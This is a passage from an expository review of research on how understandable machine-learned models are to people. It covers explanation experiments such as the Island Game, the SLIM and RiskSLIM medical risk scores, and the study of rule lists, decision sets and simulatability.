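    not(child_birthday(Day)).
```

The rule schedules a meeting every Thursday during the project unless it is a public holiday or a child's birthday. The diary would translate the rule into plain language for the user to approve. Ordinary code would still do the date arithmetic, draw the calendar and respond to the mouse, and the user would never need to read that code.

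This partly adopts the technomorphic view, because it lets most of the program work in whatever way suits the machine. It also avoids some of the problems of a friendly display, since the logic is supposed to direct the code underneath, not just describe it. But the user checks only the rule. If the code gets the date of a holiday wrong, the meeting will appear on the wrong day even though the approved rule is sensible. Someone still has to establish that the code in the lower layer follows the logic in the upper layer. Muggleton and Michie compare the two layers to a specification and the program that implements it, a relationship that can be very hard to verify.

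They proposed the diary to influence a research programme at the telephone company BT, and did not report building or testing it. They also noted that Statlog, a European project that compared about 20 learning methods on about 20 industrial data sets, had measured accuracy without trying to measure how well people could understand the results.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Michie and Johnston assumed that machines would have to adapt to people. "People's mental structures cannot be changed," they wrote. A study of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself, gives some reason to doubt this. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, so a person can't find a usable reason for its moves in either its stored numbers or its calculations.

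Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed a method for extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero, including some that appear to go beyond what human players know. They then taught the concepts to four of the world's top grandmasters, using positions chosen as typical examples of each. All four got better at solving such positions.

The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero without it having to play in a more human way, so the window seems to depend partly on what people have had a chance to learn. Browne may have learned in a similar way, on a smaller scale, during his week of preparation, though he had to find the patterns himself. Schut and her colleagues picked out ideas that could be taught, whereas Thompson's table listed every position without showing which ones had anything in common.

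Four people is a very small sample, and these four already knew an enormous number of chess patterns that they could connect a new one to. A club player shown the same positions might learn nothing from them. Solving a position that illustrates a concept is also much easier than checking AlphaZero's play. A grandmaster who has learned the idea behind one surprising move can recognise it elsewhere, but would still have trouble saying whether the next surprising move applies the same idea, applies a different one or is a mistake.

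## An experiment in which machine-written explanations helped or harmed learners

In 1988, Michie set three standards for programs that learn from data. A program meets the weak standard if its predictions improve as it receives more data, and the strong standard if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as rules. To meet the ultra-strong standard, it must also teach those rules to people, who then perform better than they would after studying the data alone. Only the ultra-strong standard requires an experiment on people, and *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reported the first documented one almost 30 years later.

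Muggleton and colleagues modelled their measure of understanding on the reading tests that schoolchildren take. They defined a program's comprehensibility as people's average accuracy when they use it to classify new cases, after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. Because people can't look again, the test also measures recall, but in one of their experiments the program appeared again beside the first question.

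### A family tree disguised as chemistry

In that experiment, 78 students with some training in the logic programming language Prolog answered questions about four programs that define family relations. Defining a great-grandparent takes eight clauses if the program can refer only to mothers and fathers, but three if it has a helper predicate meaning "parent". The helper made little difference to the students' answers. The shorter version led to slightly better answers only when the names in the program were meaningless and students answered the questions before trying to name the relation, and even then the effect was not statistically significant.

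The students had most trouble with "ancestor", whose definition takes only four clauses but refers to itself. An ancestor is either a parent or a parent of an ancestor. The students averaged about 4.2 correct answers out of seven, compared with 6.2 for "great-grandparent". They always did "ancestor" last, so tiredness may have lowered their scores, but the number of clauses was a poor guide to difficulty.

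To test the ultra-strong standard, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as an invented chemistry problem. Of 43 students, 22 first tried to work out the rules from examples, and only one succeeded. Metagol, a program that learns logic programs, found four correct rules from the same examples. The 21 who failed averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven before they saw Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards. The other 21 students saw the rules from the start and averaged 4.33, so practice cannot explain most of the gain. Some of the gain may reflect a greater willingness to answer, because guessing on the five yes-or-no questions alone would have earned 2.5 points on average.

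The grandparent relation was hard to discover when disguised this way but easy to apply once stated. An explanation has an obvious advantage with a rule of this kind. The experiment could not show how complicated a rule can become before explaining it stops helping.

### The Island Game

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Lun Ai, Muggleton, Schmid and two colleagues looked for that point using noughts and crosses. Many adults already play it too well to improve much, so the researchers disguised it as the Island Game. The game has three islands with three territories each, and each territory is marked with one or more resources. Players take turns claiming territories, and the winner is the first to hold a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Three of the eight winning lines in noughts and crosses become islands, and the other five become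 resources.

A learning program called MIPlain produced rules for positions that the player can win in one, two or three moves. To win in one move, the player completes a line. The other rules use pairs, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. To win in two moves, the player makes a move that leaves two pairs for the player and none for the opponent, who can then block only one of them. In simplified form, the rule is:

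```prolog
win_in_two(Board, Next) :-
    move(Board, Next),
    number_of_pairs(Next, me, 2),
    number_of_pairs(Next, opponent, 0).
```

The rule for winning in three moves contains this one. The player makes a single pair, the opponent must block it, and the player then makes two pairs at once. Written out in full, the rule involves counting pairs four times on boards the player has to imagine.

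Ai's slides of the same title compare MIPlain with an earlier program, MIGO, which had only the background knowledge it needed and learned to look ahead through the opponent's replies. MIPlain had more concepts, so the program it learned was smaller and took less work to apply.

Participants first chose the best move in 15 positions, five of each kind. They then trained on nine positions, having already learned what a pair was. In each, they chose between two moves and found out which was right. Half the participants also received an explanation in words and pictures of why the right move worked and where the wrong one led. Finally, everyone answered 15 more questions based on rotated and flipped versions of the original boards. Ai's group had translated MIPlain's rules into English with some manual adjustments, so the content of the explanations came from the machine but much of the wording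 was human.

### Two bounds on a useful explanation

Ai's group tried to make Michie's human window precise enough to test. They proposed two bounds on when a machine-learned rule set can help, which together form the cognitive window.

The size bound treats a learner as someone searching through possible programs for one that fits the examples. Suppose that there are *m* templates for a clause, such as "A is true if B and C are both true". With *p* predicates available and *j* conditions in each clause, the learner has to choose a template, a predicate for the conclusion and a predicate for each condition. That gives *m* × *p*⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ possible clauses. A program of *n* clauses therefore has this many candidates:

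*m*ⁿ × *p*⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

With four templates, two predicates and two conditions per clause, there are 4 × 2³ = 32 possible clauses. There are then 32² = 1,024 candidate programs with two clauses, about a million with four, and about 34 billion with seven. The bound for a group of learners is the number of candidate programs with *n* clauses, where *n* is the largest number of clauses that everyone in the group can understand. Ai and colleagues proposed that explaining a program does harm when the program comes from a set of candidates larger than this bound.

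The cost bound concerns the work of applying a rule once a person has learned it. Ai's group measured this by counting the symbols in every statement that a person would have to evaluate. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for its name and nine for its squares. The cost of one move is:

| Statement | Symbols |
|---|---|
| A move from this board to an unknown board | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |
| A move from this board to a particular new board | 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 |
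| Success | 1 |
| Total | 34 |

According to the cost bound, an explanation cannot help if applying its rule takes at least as much work as solving the problem with the minimum background knowledge. The one-move rule only tells people to do what they would have done anyway, so it should not help. The two-move rule should help, because it replaces a search through the opponent's replies with two counts of pairs. On the same scale, a statement about the number of pairs scores 1 + 10 + 1 + 1 = 13, so two of them take less work than imagining a single reply.

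This measure adds up all the work in a solution, whereas Halford's relational complexity depends only on the hardest step. A long series of easy steps can therefore score higher than a single step that nobody can manage. The measure also counts all nine squares every time a board appears, although the current board is on the screen and a practised player may see it as a few chunks.

### Better at two moves, worse at three

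Ai's group recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They analysed the 58 whose initial scores were within one standard deviation of the mean, leaving out people who already played well and people who may have struggled with the software. Of the 58, 29 received explanations and 29 did not. The *p*-values below are the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if explanations had no effect.

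| Moves needed to win | What the rule tells the player to do | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One | Complete a line | No benefit |
| Two | Make two pairs and leave the opponent none | Better choices (*p* = 0.028) |
| Three | Make one pair, then use the two-move rule after the block | Worse choices (*p* = 0.005) |

The harm is more surprising than the benefit, since the explanations were correct and people could ignore them. The statistical evidence for the harm is also stronger. A standard correction for testing three kinds of position would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only the harm would still be significant. Ai's group defined harm as doing worse than people without explanations, but they describe this result as a fall in the explained group's own scores after training. The two groups had started level on three-move positions.

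Three earlier trials used ordinary noughts and crosses, with undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and another sample from Mechanical Turk. None showed a consistent effect. Ai's group thought that the adults knew the game too well to improve, and that the pupils had limited attention and received too much information. Both explanations are plausible, and changing the game was a sensible response. But the positive result came only on the fourth attempt, and only among people with middling initial scores, so the experiment needs to be repeated with the game and the selection rule fixed in advance.

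A student sample from the University of Bamberg was too small to replicate the experiment. It began with 13 people, and selection by initial score left seven who received explanations and two who did not.

### Where the clause limit came from

To estimate how many clauses people can learn, Ai's group asked participants to describe their strategies and got descriptions from 30 of the same 90 recruits and from the 13 students. When describing three-move wins, the recruits rarely covered more than one pair count, and the students rarely covered more than two. Ai's group took this to mean that the recruits could manage two clauses and the students four, then counted the harm from the three-move explanations as confirmation that exceeding these bounds is harmful. The bounds therefore came from the same experiment that was supposed to test them. Bain and Muggleton's earlier cap of 7 ± 2 clauses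 was at least independent of their own results, though it rested on Miller's work on remembering lists.

The formula adds little information beyond the clause count. A limit of two clauses gives 1,024 candidate programs with two predicates and 65,536 with four, even though the learners are the same. If the number of candidates limited what people could learn, they should have managed fewer clauses when there were more predicates. Testing this would require programs with the same number of clauses but different numbers of predicates, and the Island Game did not include any.

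People could also play better than they could describe their play. None of the 86 answers about three-move wins described the whole rule in order. Yet students who had received explanations chose the right move in 74% of the three-move positions they were asked to describe, even though the software tended to select positions where they had been wrong or hesitant. Explanations had helped with two-move wins, but only two of the 37 answers about them from recruits with explanations gave the full rule. So the number of clauses people can write down is a doubtful measure of how many they can use.

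It is also unclear why a large search should make an explanation worse than none, since reading a rule spares people the search through a million candidates that they would face with only examples. Ai and colleagues suggested in a later paper that people learn part of a long rule and then act on an incomplete strategy. In the Island Game, for example, a player might remember to make a pair but forget to check what will be possible after the block. The player would then have failed to retain the whole rule, and keeping it on the screen might prevent that.

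The experiment can't separate the length of a rule from the difficulty of the position, because three-move wins have a longer rule and also require looking further ahead. Explaining the same three-move positions in a short and a long version would show whether length caused the harm. *Explainable and interpretable machine learning and data mining* (2024), a survey that Schmid co-wrote, cites the Island Game study when it warns that unnecessary explanations can cause cognitive overload. The study measured choices and descriptions, so overload is an interpretation of its results. Measuring mental effort would help test that interpretation.

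### Merging before sorting

The research group next asked whether people learn a complicated procedure more easily if they first learn one of its parts. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people to put fruit in order of weight. Participants could not see the weights but could compare any two pieces of fruit on a balance. One lesson covered merging, which combines two ordered rows into one. The other covered sorting a row from scratch, which can be done by merging short rows into longer ones.

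A program that already has a predicate for merging can define sorting in three clauses using eight predicates. Without that predicate, the definition takes five clauses and six predicates. Ai and colleagues compared the search spaces by raising the number of predicates to the power of the number of clauses, which gives 8³ = 512 with merging and 6⁵ = 7,776 without. They predicted that people would sort better if they learned merging first.

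Ai and colleagues recruited 124 people and analysed 79 with middling scores on a reasoning test, in four groups of about 20. Two groups learned merging first and two learned sorting first. In each pair, one group received explanations of merging based on rules that Metagol's successor had learned. People who learned merging first scored better at sorting (*p* = 0.001), but that may be because they had learned sorting more recently. The sorting test always came last, so people who learned sorting first had a merging lesson between their sorting lesson and the test. The researchers acknowledged that such order effects were difficult to eliminate.

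Explanations had no significant effect on scores for merging or sorting. Ai and colleagues had predicted that explanations would not help with merging, because the learned rules already used the minimum of background knowledge and so could not make the task less work. Unlike the clause limit in the Island Game, this prediction did not depend on the participants' answers. But the result is weak support for the theory, since the groups were small and the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

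Ai and colleagues also compared 24 sorting algorithms with the order in which people weighed fruit. One of these, quicksort, is an efficient method that divides a row around a chosen item. Of the 20 people who learned merging first with explanations, seven used something like quicksort in training and 13 did in the test. Answers that used it scored higher than the group's other answers (0.83 against 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1). Ai and colleagues concluded that explanations combined with the right order of lessons led people to better strategies. But among the 19 people who learned sorting first without explanations, the number using insertion sort, which places each item into a row already in order, rose from seven to 18, and those answers had a larger advantage (0.88 against 0.64). With practice, people may simply have settled on a method that worked.

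Ai's doctoral thesis, *Effects of machine-learned logic theories on human comprehension in machine-human teaching* (2023), draws on this line of work and describes its theory as preliminary.

### Explanations that only the language models preferred

Writing explanations by hand for every new subject takes expert time. In a later study, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had language models turn learned logic programs into English to teach people how to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test divides the suspect parts as evenly as it can. With four suspect parts, a test that separates two from two gives 1 bit of information, while one that separates one from three gives about 0.81 bits.

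Three language models rated the new explanations above the handmade templates from the Island Game and sorting studies. Two of these models had also written explanations. Ai and colleagues checked the highest-rated explanations for errors and chose from them for a trial with 150 people. Of the 144 people they analysed, 40 learned from feedback alone, 62 also read the models' explanations, and 42 read short ones by an expert. The three groups did not differ significantly in finding circuit faults or in two related tasks, which were locating a blockage in water pipes and searching an ordered list.

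A further analysis grouped people by their performance in the first trial. Among the 56 who started well, those with the expert's explanations did better on circuits than those without explanations (*p* = 0.046) and those with the models' explanations (*p* = 0.038). The expert had stated the main decision rule briefly, while the models' explanations were longer and more elaborate. This fits the idea that an explanation can take more effort than it saves, but Ai and colleagues had not planned the comparison, and the two kinds of explanation differed in more than length. The researchers also say earlier studies consistently found a need to balance an explanation's complexity against the task's. Of the studies described here, only the Island Game study found that explanations did harm.

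DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the chosen explanations, are well behind the models of late 2026, so the trial is weak evidence of how well a current model could teach. The mismatch between the judges' ratings and people's learning is a more lasting reason for caution, because a developer who selects explanations by such ratings may favor detail that readers can't use.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends Michie's ultra-strong standard as a central aim for AI systems that do research, and proposes that they adapt their explanations to what each reader already knows. It also warns that language models can give persuasive explanations that do not reflect how they reached a conclusion. Such an explanation could still meet the standard, because a reader can learn a useful rule from a false account of where it came from. None of these experiments tested whether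 people could find a mistake in a rule. An experiment that measured whether learners could check a machine's rules would have to include some wrong ones.

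## Risk scores and rule lists kept short by design

Ai's group judged the size of a rule after a machine had learned it, but other methods limit the size of a model during training. Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin developed two such methods for medical risk scores, which let doctors estimate a risk by adding a few small whole numbers. CHADS₂, for example, estimates the risk of stroke by giving one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke.

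A panel of experts chose the points for CHADS₂ without fitting them to data. Other scores are made by rounding a statistical model's coefficients to whole numbers. Rounding can make a score much worse, because any coefficient between −0.5 and 0.5 becomes zero and its feature drops out. Ustun and Rudin wanted a computer to find the best short score directly.

### A charge for every feature

Their first method, SLIM, produces a yes-or-no prediction. As Ustun and Rudin (2015) explain in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, it looks for the points that make this sum as small as possible:

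share of cases misclassified + *C* × number of features used

The points must be whole numbers within a set range, such as −10 to 10. The penalty *C* is the largest loss of accuracy allowed for removing one feature. Suppose *C* is 0.01, the best score with five features gets 20% of cases wrong, and the best with four gets 20.5% wrong. Adding 0.01 per feature to each error rate gives 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 for five features and 0.205 + 0.04 = 0.245 for four, so SLIM selects the four-feature score. A further term, too small to affect accuracy or the number of features, makes SLIM select points of 1 and 1 over points of 2 and 2.

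The penalty can differ between features. If doctors prefer one test to another, they can give the second a larger penalty, so that the score uses it instead of the first only if it improves accuracy by, say, two percentage points more. They can also set fixed limits, such as a maximum number of features or false alarms.

The second method, RiskSLIM, estimates a probability. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) replaced the share of errors with the logistic loss, which is larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. If the total favours the true outcome by *s* points, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ). The loss is about 0.05 for a total three points in favour of the true outcome and about 3.05 for one three points against it. The user can impose a firm cap on the number of features by adding it as a constraint and setting the penalty per feature almost to zero.

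### How the solver finds the best score

There are far too many possible risk scores to try them all. Ustun and Rudin's seizure data had 87 inputs. Choosing six of them and giving each a nonzero whole number from −5 to 5 allows about 500 trillion scores.

RiskSLIM avoids most of this work by ruling out many scores at once. It divides the possible scores into regions, such as those that give an earlier seizure at most two points and those that give it three or more. For each region, it temporarily allows fractional points and calculates a bound on the sum that no score in the region can beat. If the bound is worse than the sum for the best score found so far, RiskSLIM discards the whole region. Otherwise it divides the region again.

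Calculating the exact loss requires going through every patient's record, so the solver mostly uses an approximation. The loss is shaped like a bowl, and a flat surface that touches a bowl at one point lies below it everywhere else. The solver builds its approximation from such surfaces and adds another whenever it tests a new whole-number score. Because the approximation is never higher than the exact loss, the solver cannot wrongly discard the best score.

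When the best score found is as good as the bound on all the remaining regions, the solver has proved that nothing better exists under the user's restrictions. The proof covers only the training data, but a user who is disappointed with the result of a cap can be sure that the restrictions are the cause, not a poor search. In tests on six data sets with a cap of five features, RiskSLIM had 20 minutes for each model. It found provably best scores for identifying poisonous mushrooms and for detecting breast cancer from mammograms. For spam e-mail, it could not rule out a score whose sum was 27.8% lower.

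### From brain waves to the risk of a seizure

RiskSLIM produced 2HELPS2B, a risk score for hospital patients whose brain activity is being monitored with an electroencephalogram (EEG). The score uses five features of the EEG and one from the patient's history. The table lists the points and adds them up for an imaginary patient who has had a seizure before and whose EEG shows discharges repeating 2.5 times a second on one side of the brain.

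| Finding | Points | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| A repeating pattern faster than twice a second | 1 | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 | 0 |
| Any of three named patterns, including repeating discharges on one side | 1 | 1 |
| Extra rhythmic, fast or sharp activity on top of one of those three patterns | 1 | 0 |
| An earlier seizure, or a recent suspected one | 1 | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic bursts that may be the start of a seizure | 2 | 0 |
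| Total | | 3 |

The doctor then looks up the predicted risk for that total. In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020) compared the predicted risks with what happened to 2,111 new patients at six medical centres.

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
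| Patients who had a seizure | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The imaginary patient therefore has a predicted risk of 50%. The predictions follow the formula 1/(1 + e³⁻ˢ), where *s* is the total, so each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. The new patients had seizures slightly more often than predicted at most totals, but the average error was only 4%.

In practice, doctors need even less detail than the table provides. Struck and colleagues recommend one hour of monitoring for a score of 0, at least 12 hours for a score of 1 and at least 24 hours for any higher score.

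A score can work less well in a new setting. In *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied 2HELPS2B to 670 short EEG recordings, most of them 20 to 30 minutes long. Higher scores were still associated with more seizures. But of the 347 recordings that scored at least one point, 295 (85%) came from patients with a history of seizures, which earns a point by itself, so a doctor could have known those scores were above zero without looking at the EEG.

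Memory capacity hardly limits anyone's ability to work out such a score. A doctor adds one number at a time and has to remember only the running total, so a score with 30 features would take longer, but no single step would be harder. Memory limits matter more when someone judges whether the points are sensible. For example, discharges on one side of the brain earn one point, with a second if they repeat fast enough and a third if there is sharp activity on top of them. A reviewer has to think about how these three features combine to decide whether together they justify a risk of 50%.

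### Who chose the number of features

Ustun and Rudin do cite Miller. They write that short scores help because "humans can only handle a few cognitive entities at once", and give the number as 7 ± 2, with a reference that dates Miller's work to 1984 instead of 1956. They add that people have serious trouble estimating the association between three or more variables, which is closer to the task of judging a score. But these remarks come in a discussion of a finished model. The caps had other origins:

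| Model | Cap on features | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SLIM score for sleep apnoea | 5 | Other doctors could understand it quickly |
| 2HELPS2B | 6 | Doctors could easily validate it |
| Later RiskSLIM score for seizures | 4 | Easy to validate and use in intensive care |
| RiskSLIM comparisons on public data | 2 to 10 | The range of sizes in practical use |

The doctors who worked with Ustun and Rudin asked for the limits of five and four based on clinical judgment. The match between the later limit and Cowan's four seems to be a coincidence. Computation did not require the limits. Small whole numbers make the search easier, but when SLIM had no set limit on length, it used 34 features to detect spam.

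The doctors wanted a shorter seizure score because a single feature could require several checks. One feature of 2HELPS2B is whether any of three patterns is present, and another may require checking the speed of several patterns. The new limits therefore also restricted which kinds of features could appear together and how many speed thresholds a doctor would have to check. Ustun and Rudin suggest going further and penalizing each feature according to how hard it is for a doctor to evaluate. That would fit the task better than counting features, but someone would have to measure the difficulty.

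### One model as a score, a list and a set

The apnoea score shows how easily people can misread a short model. Sleep apnoea is a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or over, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30 and another 2 for a BMI of at least 40, and loses 6 for being a woman. The model predicts apnoea if the total is above 1.

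Ustun and Rudin report that the doctors used the score to come up with a simple rule. For a man, the rule predicts apnoea if he is 60 or over, has high blood pressure or has a BMI of at least 30. For a woman, it predicts apnoea if her BMI is at least 40 and she either is 60 or over or has high blood pressure.

The rule for women is wrong for two of the 12 possible combinations of age group, blood pressure and BMI group. For example, a woman of 65 with high blood pressure and a BMI of 25 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so the score predicts apnoea, but the rule does not. Adding up five numbers is easy, but turning them into a rule requires working out the total for every combination. This is only one example, but it involved experts, plenty of time and a model with just five features.

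A rule list expresses a model as a series of tests and stops at the first one that applies. This list makes exactly the same predictions as the apnoea score:

```text
if 60 or over and high blood pressure:  apnoea
else if woman and BMI under 40:         no apnoea
else if 60 or over:                     apnoea
else if high blood pressure:            apnoea
else if man and BMI at least 30:        apnoea
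else:                                   no apnoea
```

The third line seems to apply to everyone aged 60 or over, but it does not apply to a 65-year-old woman with normal blood pressure and a BMI of 25, because the second line already covers her. To understand any line, a reader has to consider all the lines above it.

A decision set has no order, and each rule has to be true by itself:

```text
apnoea if any of these is true:
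  60 or over and high blood pressure
  man and 60 or over
  man and high blood pressure
  man and BMI at least 30
  BMI at least 40 and 60 or over
  BMI at least 40 and high blood pressure
otherwise no apnoea
```

The set has one more rule than the list, but it may be easier to check because a doctor can consider each rule without remembering the others. Checking that no rule is missing still requires thinking about the whole set.

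Overlapping rules are a problem when they predict different things. Ustun and Rudin show seven rules that the program C5.0 learned for classifying mushrooms. One rule classifies a mushroom as safe if it has no smell, no bruises and no scales on the lower stalk, while another classifies it as poisonous if it leaves a green spore print. A mushroom could fit both rules, and a reader would then need to know how the program resolves the conflict.

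Methods for learning these models restrict different quantities. SLIM penalises each feature used. CORELS, a method for learning rule lists that Elaine Angelino, Rudin and colleagues developed, penalises each rule. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues' method for decision sets favours fewer rules, fewer conditions and less overlap. Penalising overlap comes closest to limiting what a reader has to consider together. The other penalties are for length, so by those measures the list above is simpler than the set.

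### What a short model costs

Short scores can be as accurate as much larger models. The table, from Ustun and Rudin's comparison, gives error rates on new cases, with the number of features in brackets. Lasso is a statistical method that also tends to use few features but allows fractional coefficients. The support vector machine is a more flexible model that people cannot easily read.

| Data set | SLIM | Lasso | Support vector machine |
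|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer biopsies | 3.4% (2) | 3.4% (9) | 3.5% (9) |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 0.0% (7) | 0.0% (21) | 0.0% (113) |
| Company bankruptcies | 0.8% (3) | 0.0% (3) | 0.4% (6) |
| Spam e-mail | 6.3% (34) | 10.0% (28) | 13.7% (57) |

The short score lost no accuracy on the biopsy and mushroom data. On the bankruptcy data, the differences amount to one or two companies out of 250. SLIM did best on spam, but only with a score too long for anyone to grasp as a whole.

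A firm cap on the number of features can reduce accuracy more. The five-feature apnoea score detected 61.4% of patients with the condition. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model for estimating probabilities, used 30 features and detected 66.0%, with about the same rate of false alarms. The short score would therefore miss about five more of every 100 patients with apnoea.

The seizure data allow a finer comparison using the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had a seizure above a random patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

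| Seizure model | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with no cap | 26 | 0.845 |
| 2HELPS2B | 6 | 0.819 |
| Later RiskSLIM score | 4 | 0.801 |
| Logistic regression with a cap of four | 4 | 0.742 |

Cutting the number of features from 26 to four reduced performance by 0.044 with RiskSLIM and by 0.103 with logistic regression. Much of the performance that seems to be lost by using a short model can therefore come from a poor method of shortening it. Ustun and Rudin point out that practitioners who use such methods may overestimate how much a restriction reduces performance.

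Careful optimisation does not always improve the ranking. On data about whether released prisoners were arrested again, RiskSLIM scored 0.699 for ranking, and a crude method that gives every chosen feature one point for or against scored 0.698. But the crude method's probabilities had an average error of 21.8%, compared with 2.4% for RiskSLIM. The difference matters to a judge or doctor who uses the probability, and much less to someone who only needs to know which cases to look at first.

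Ustun and Rudin also did not test gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, in either study. These models often do better than neural networks on tables of data, according to *Overlooked and Underutilized* by Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), and methods for tables have had several more years to improve. Ustun and Rudin's results show that short scores can match other models that were common at the time, but not how much less accurate short scores would be than the best models of 2026.

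### The argument from many good models

In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argued that a data set often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. If these models are numerous and varied enough, at least one is likely to be simple. Developers of high-stakes systems should therefore look for a simple model before they accept one that nobody can follow.

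The mushroom data fit well with the argument that a short model is likely to exist when there are many good models. SLIM, lasso, C5.0 and a support vector machine all made perfect predictions, using between seven and 113 features. But mushrooms are an easy case, since smell alone identifies most of the poisonous ones. The argument does not guarantee a short model for any particular problem. For apnoea and seizures, a search for the best short score still left a gap in performance.

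If several short scores predict equally well from different features, a doctor who finds one of them convincing can't conclude that its features are the ones that matter.

The argument is weakest for images and text, where single inputs mean little. A list of six pixels cannot identify a bird, and a person could not judge whether they were the right six. Words carry more meaning than pixels, but their meaning depends on the words around them. The probabilities from RiskSLIM's five-feature spam score had an average error of 11.7%, its worst result on the six data sets. The score adds points for dollar signs and the words "remove" and "free", and subtracts points for "HP" and "George". The legitimate messages came partly from the personal mail of a Hewlett-Packard employee named George, so the score would not work well for anyone else. The score is short enough for a reader to notice this at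 once, which is an advantage even when the model is poor.

### Four reasons for refusing credit

US law applies a similar limit to explanations. Regulation B requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The official commentary says the regulation does not require a specific number of reasons, but that giving more than four is "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The comment cites no research and does not explain why the number is four.

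Lenders have an incentive to follow the comment, although it does not forbid a fifth reason. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects lenders from civil liability when they act in good faith on an official interpretation, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Supplement I to Part 202 Official Staff Interpretations* (2003).

The guidance limits only what the applicant reads, so a lender can use hundreds of features and still give four reasons. The four largest losses of points are a fair summary of a simple score, but a list of separate reasons can mislead if the model's features interact. An applicant might read that her income and the size of the loan both counted against her, when the same income would have been no problem with a smaller loan. She may learn from the four reasons what to change, but she cannot use them to check whether the model treated her correctly.

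### Grouping features into parts

Karolczak and Stefanowski, of Poznan University of Technology, would keep all the features but present them in groups. They still use Miller's number, writing that someone who reads a table row with 500 columns has to take in one value after another, "rapidly exceeding the 7±2 limit of working memory".

They propose that a model should explain its predictions with prototypical parts. Each part is a small group of features, with a range of values for every feature. For example, an area of at least 250 square metres, a distance of no more than two kilometres from the centre and a construction date of 2020 or later might form a part that people would recognise as "luxury property". The reader could then judge one familiar idea instead of three numbers. ProtoPNet, an image model that Rudin helped to develop, already does something similar. It classifies a bird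 by comparing patches of the picture with typical patches from its training images.

Karolczak and Stefanowski treat such a group as a single unit in memory, but Cowan defines a chunk by associations that a person has already learned. "Luxury property" may be a chunk for anyone who has looked for a home, but a new combination of laboratory results does not become one just because a model uses it. Karolczak and Stefanowski accept that some groups will make no sense to people, and see this as useful. If a model predicts financial risk from a range of applicant numbers combined with the time of day, a reader can tell that something is wrong.

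Grouping also hides the relations inside each unit, as does the chunking that Halford's group described. A reviewer who accepts "luxury property" may not ask why the limit is 250 square metres, or what happens to a home of 249. Karolczak and Stefanowski acknowledge that a model with too many groups would overload the reader just as a long list of features does.

They offer no method for finding such groups and no experiment on readers. Neural networks that learn prototypical parts from tables are still rare, partly because table columns, unlike image pixels, have no natural neighbours. Karolczak and Stefanowski describe the cognitive benefits as "largely unproven" in demanding real-world settings. They call for studies of how the size of an explanation affects people's performance and response time, to give designers of models for tables a counterpart to Miller's rule based on the task.

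## Experiments on whether smaller models are easier to check

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a model is easier to check when it is short and people can see how it works. The 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. They were better at predicting the model's output when the model was short and visible, but no more likely to follow its correct predictions. In three of the four experiments, seeing how the model worked made them worse at correcting its mistakes.

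### Two features or eight

The apartments were on the Upper West Side of Manhattan. People saw eight facts about each one: the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the floor area, the days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and a school. The smaller model used only two of these:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives $350,000 + $925,000 − $260,000 = $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1 million. The larger model used the same figures and added terms for the other six features. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how they saw the model, not from its predictions.

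Four groups of people had either the small model or the large one, with its workings either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. People with a model practiced on ten apartments, for which they saw the real sale prices, and then went through twelve new apartments. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves.

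The large model used all eight available features, and the small model used the two that best predicted the price. Neither size was based on memory research. Two is below both Cowan's limit of four and Miller's of seven, and eight is above both, so the experiments could show that size matters but not where a limit lies.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered three hypotheses for the first experiment. They expected people to be best at working out the output of the small visible model, a measure called simulatability. They expected people to follow that model's output more closely than the large hidden model's on ordinary apartments. They expected the groups to differ in how well they corrected the model on two unusual apartments, but did not predict which group would do better, because understanding a model could make people either more alert to its mistakes or more willing to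 trust it. Three more experiments followed, each with its own registered hypotheses and new participants.

| Experiment | People recruited | Predicting the output | Following the model on ordinary apartments | Correcting it on unusual apartments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
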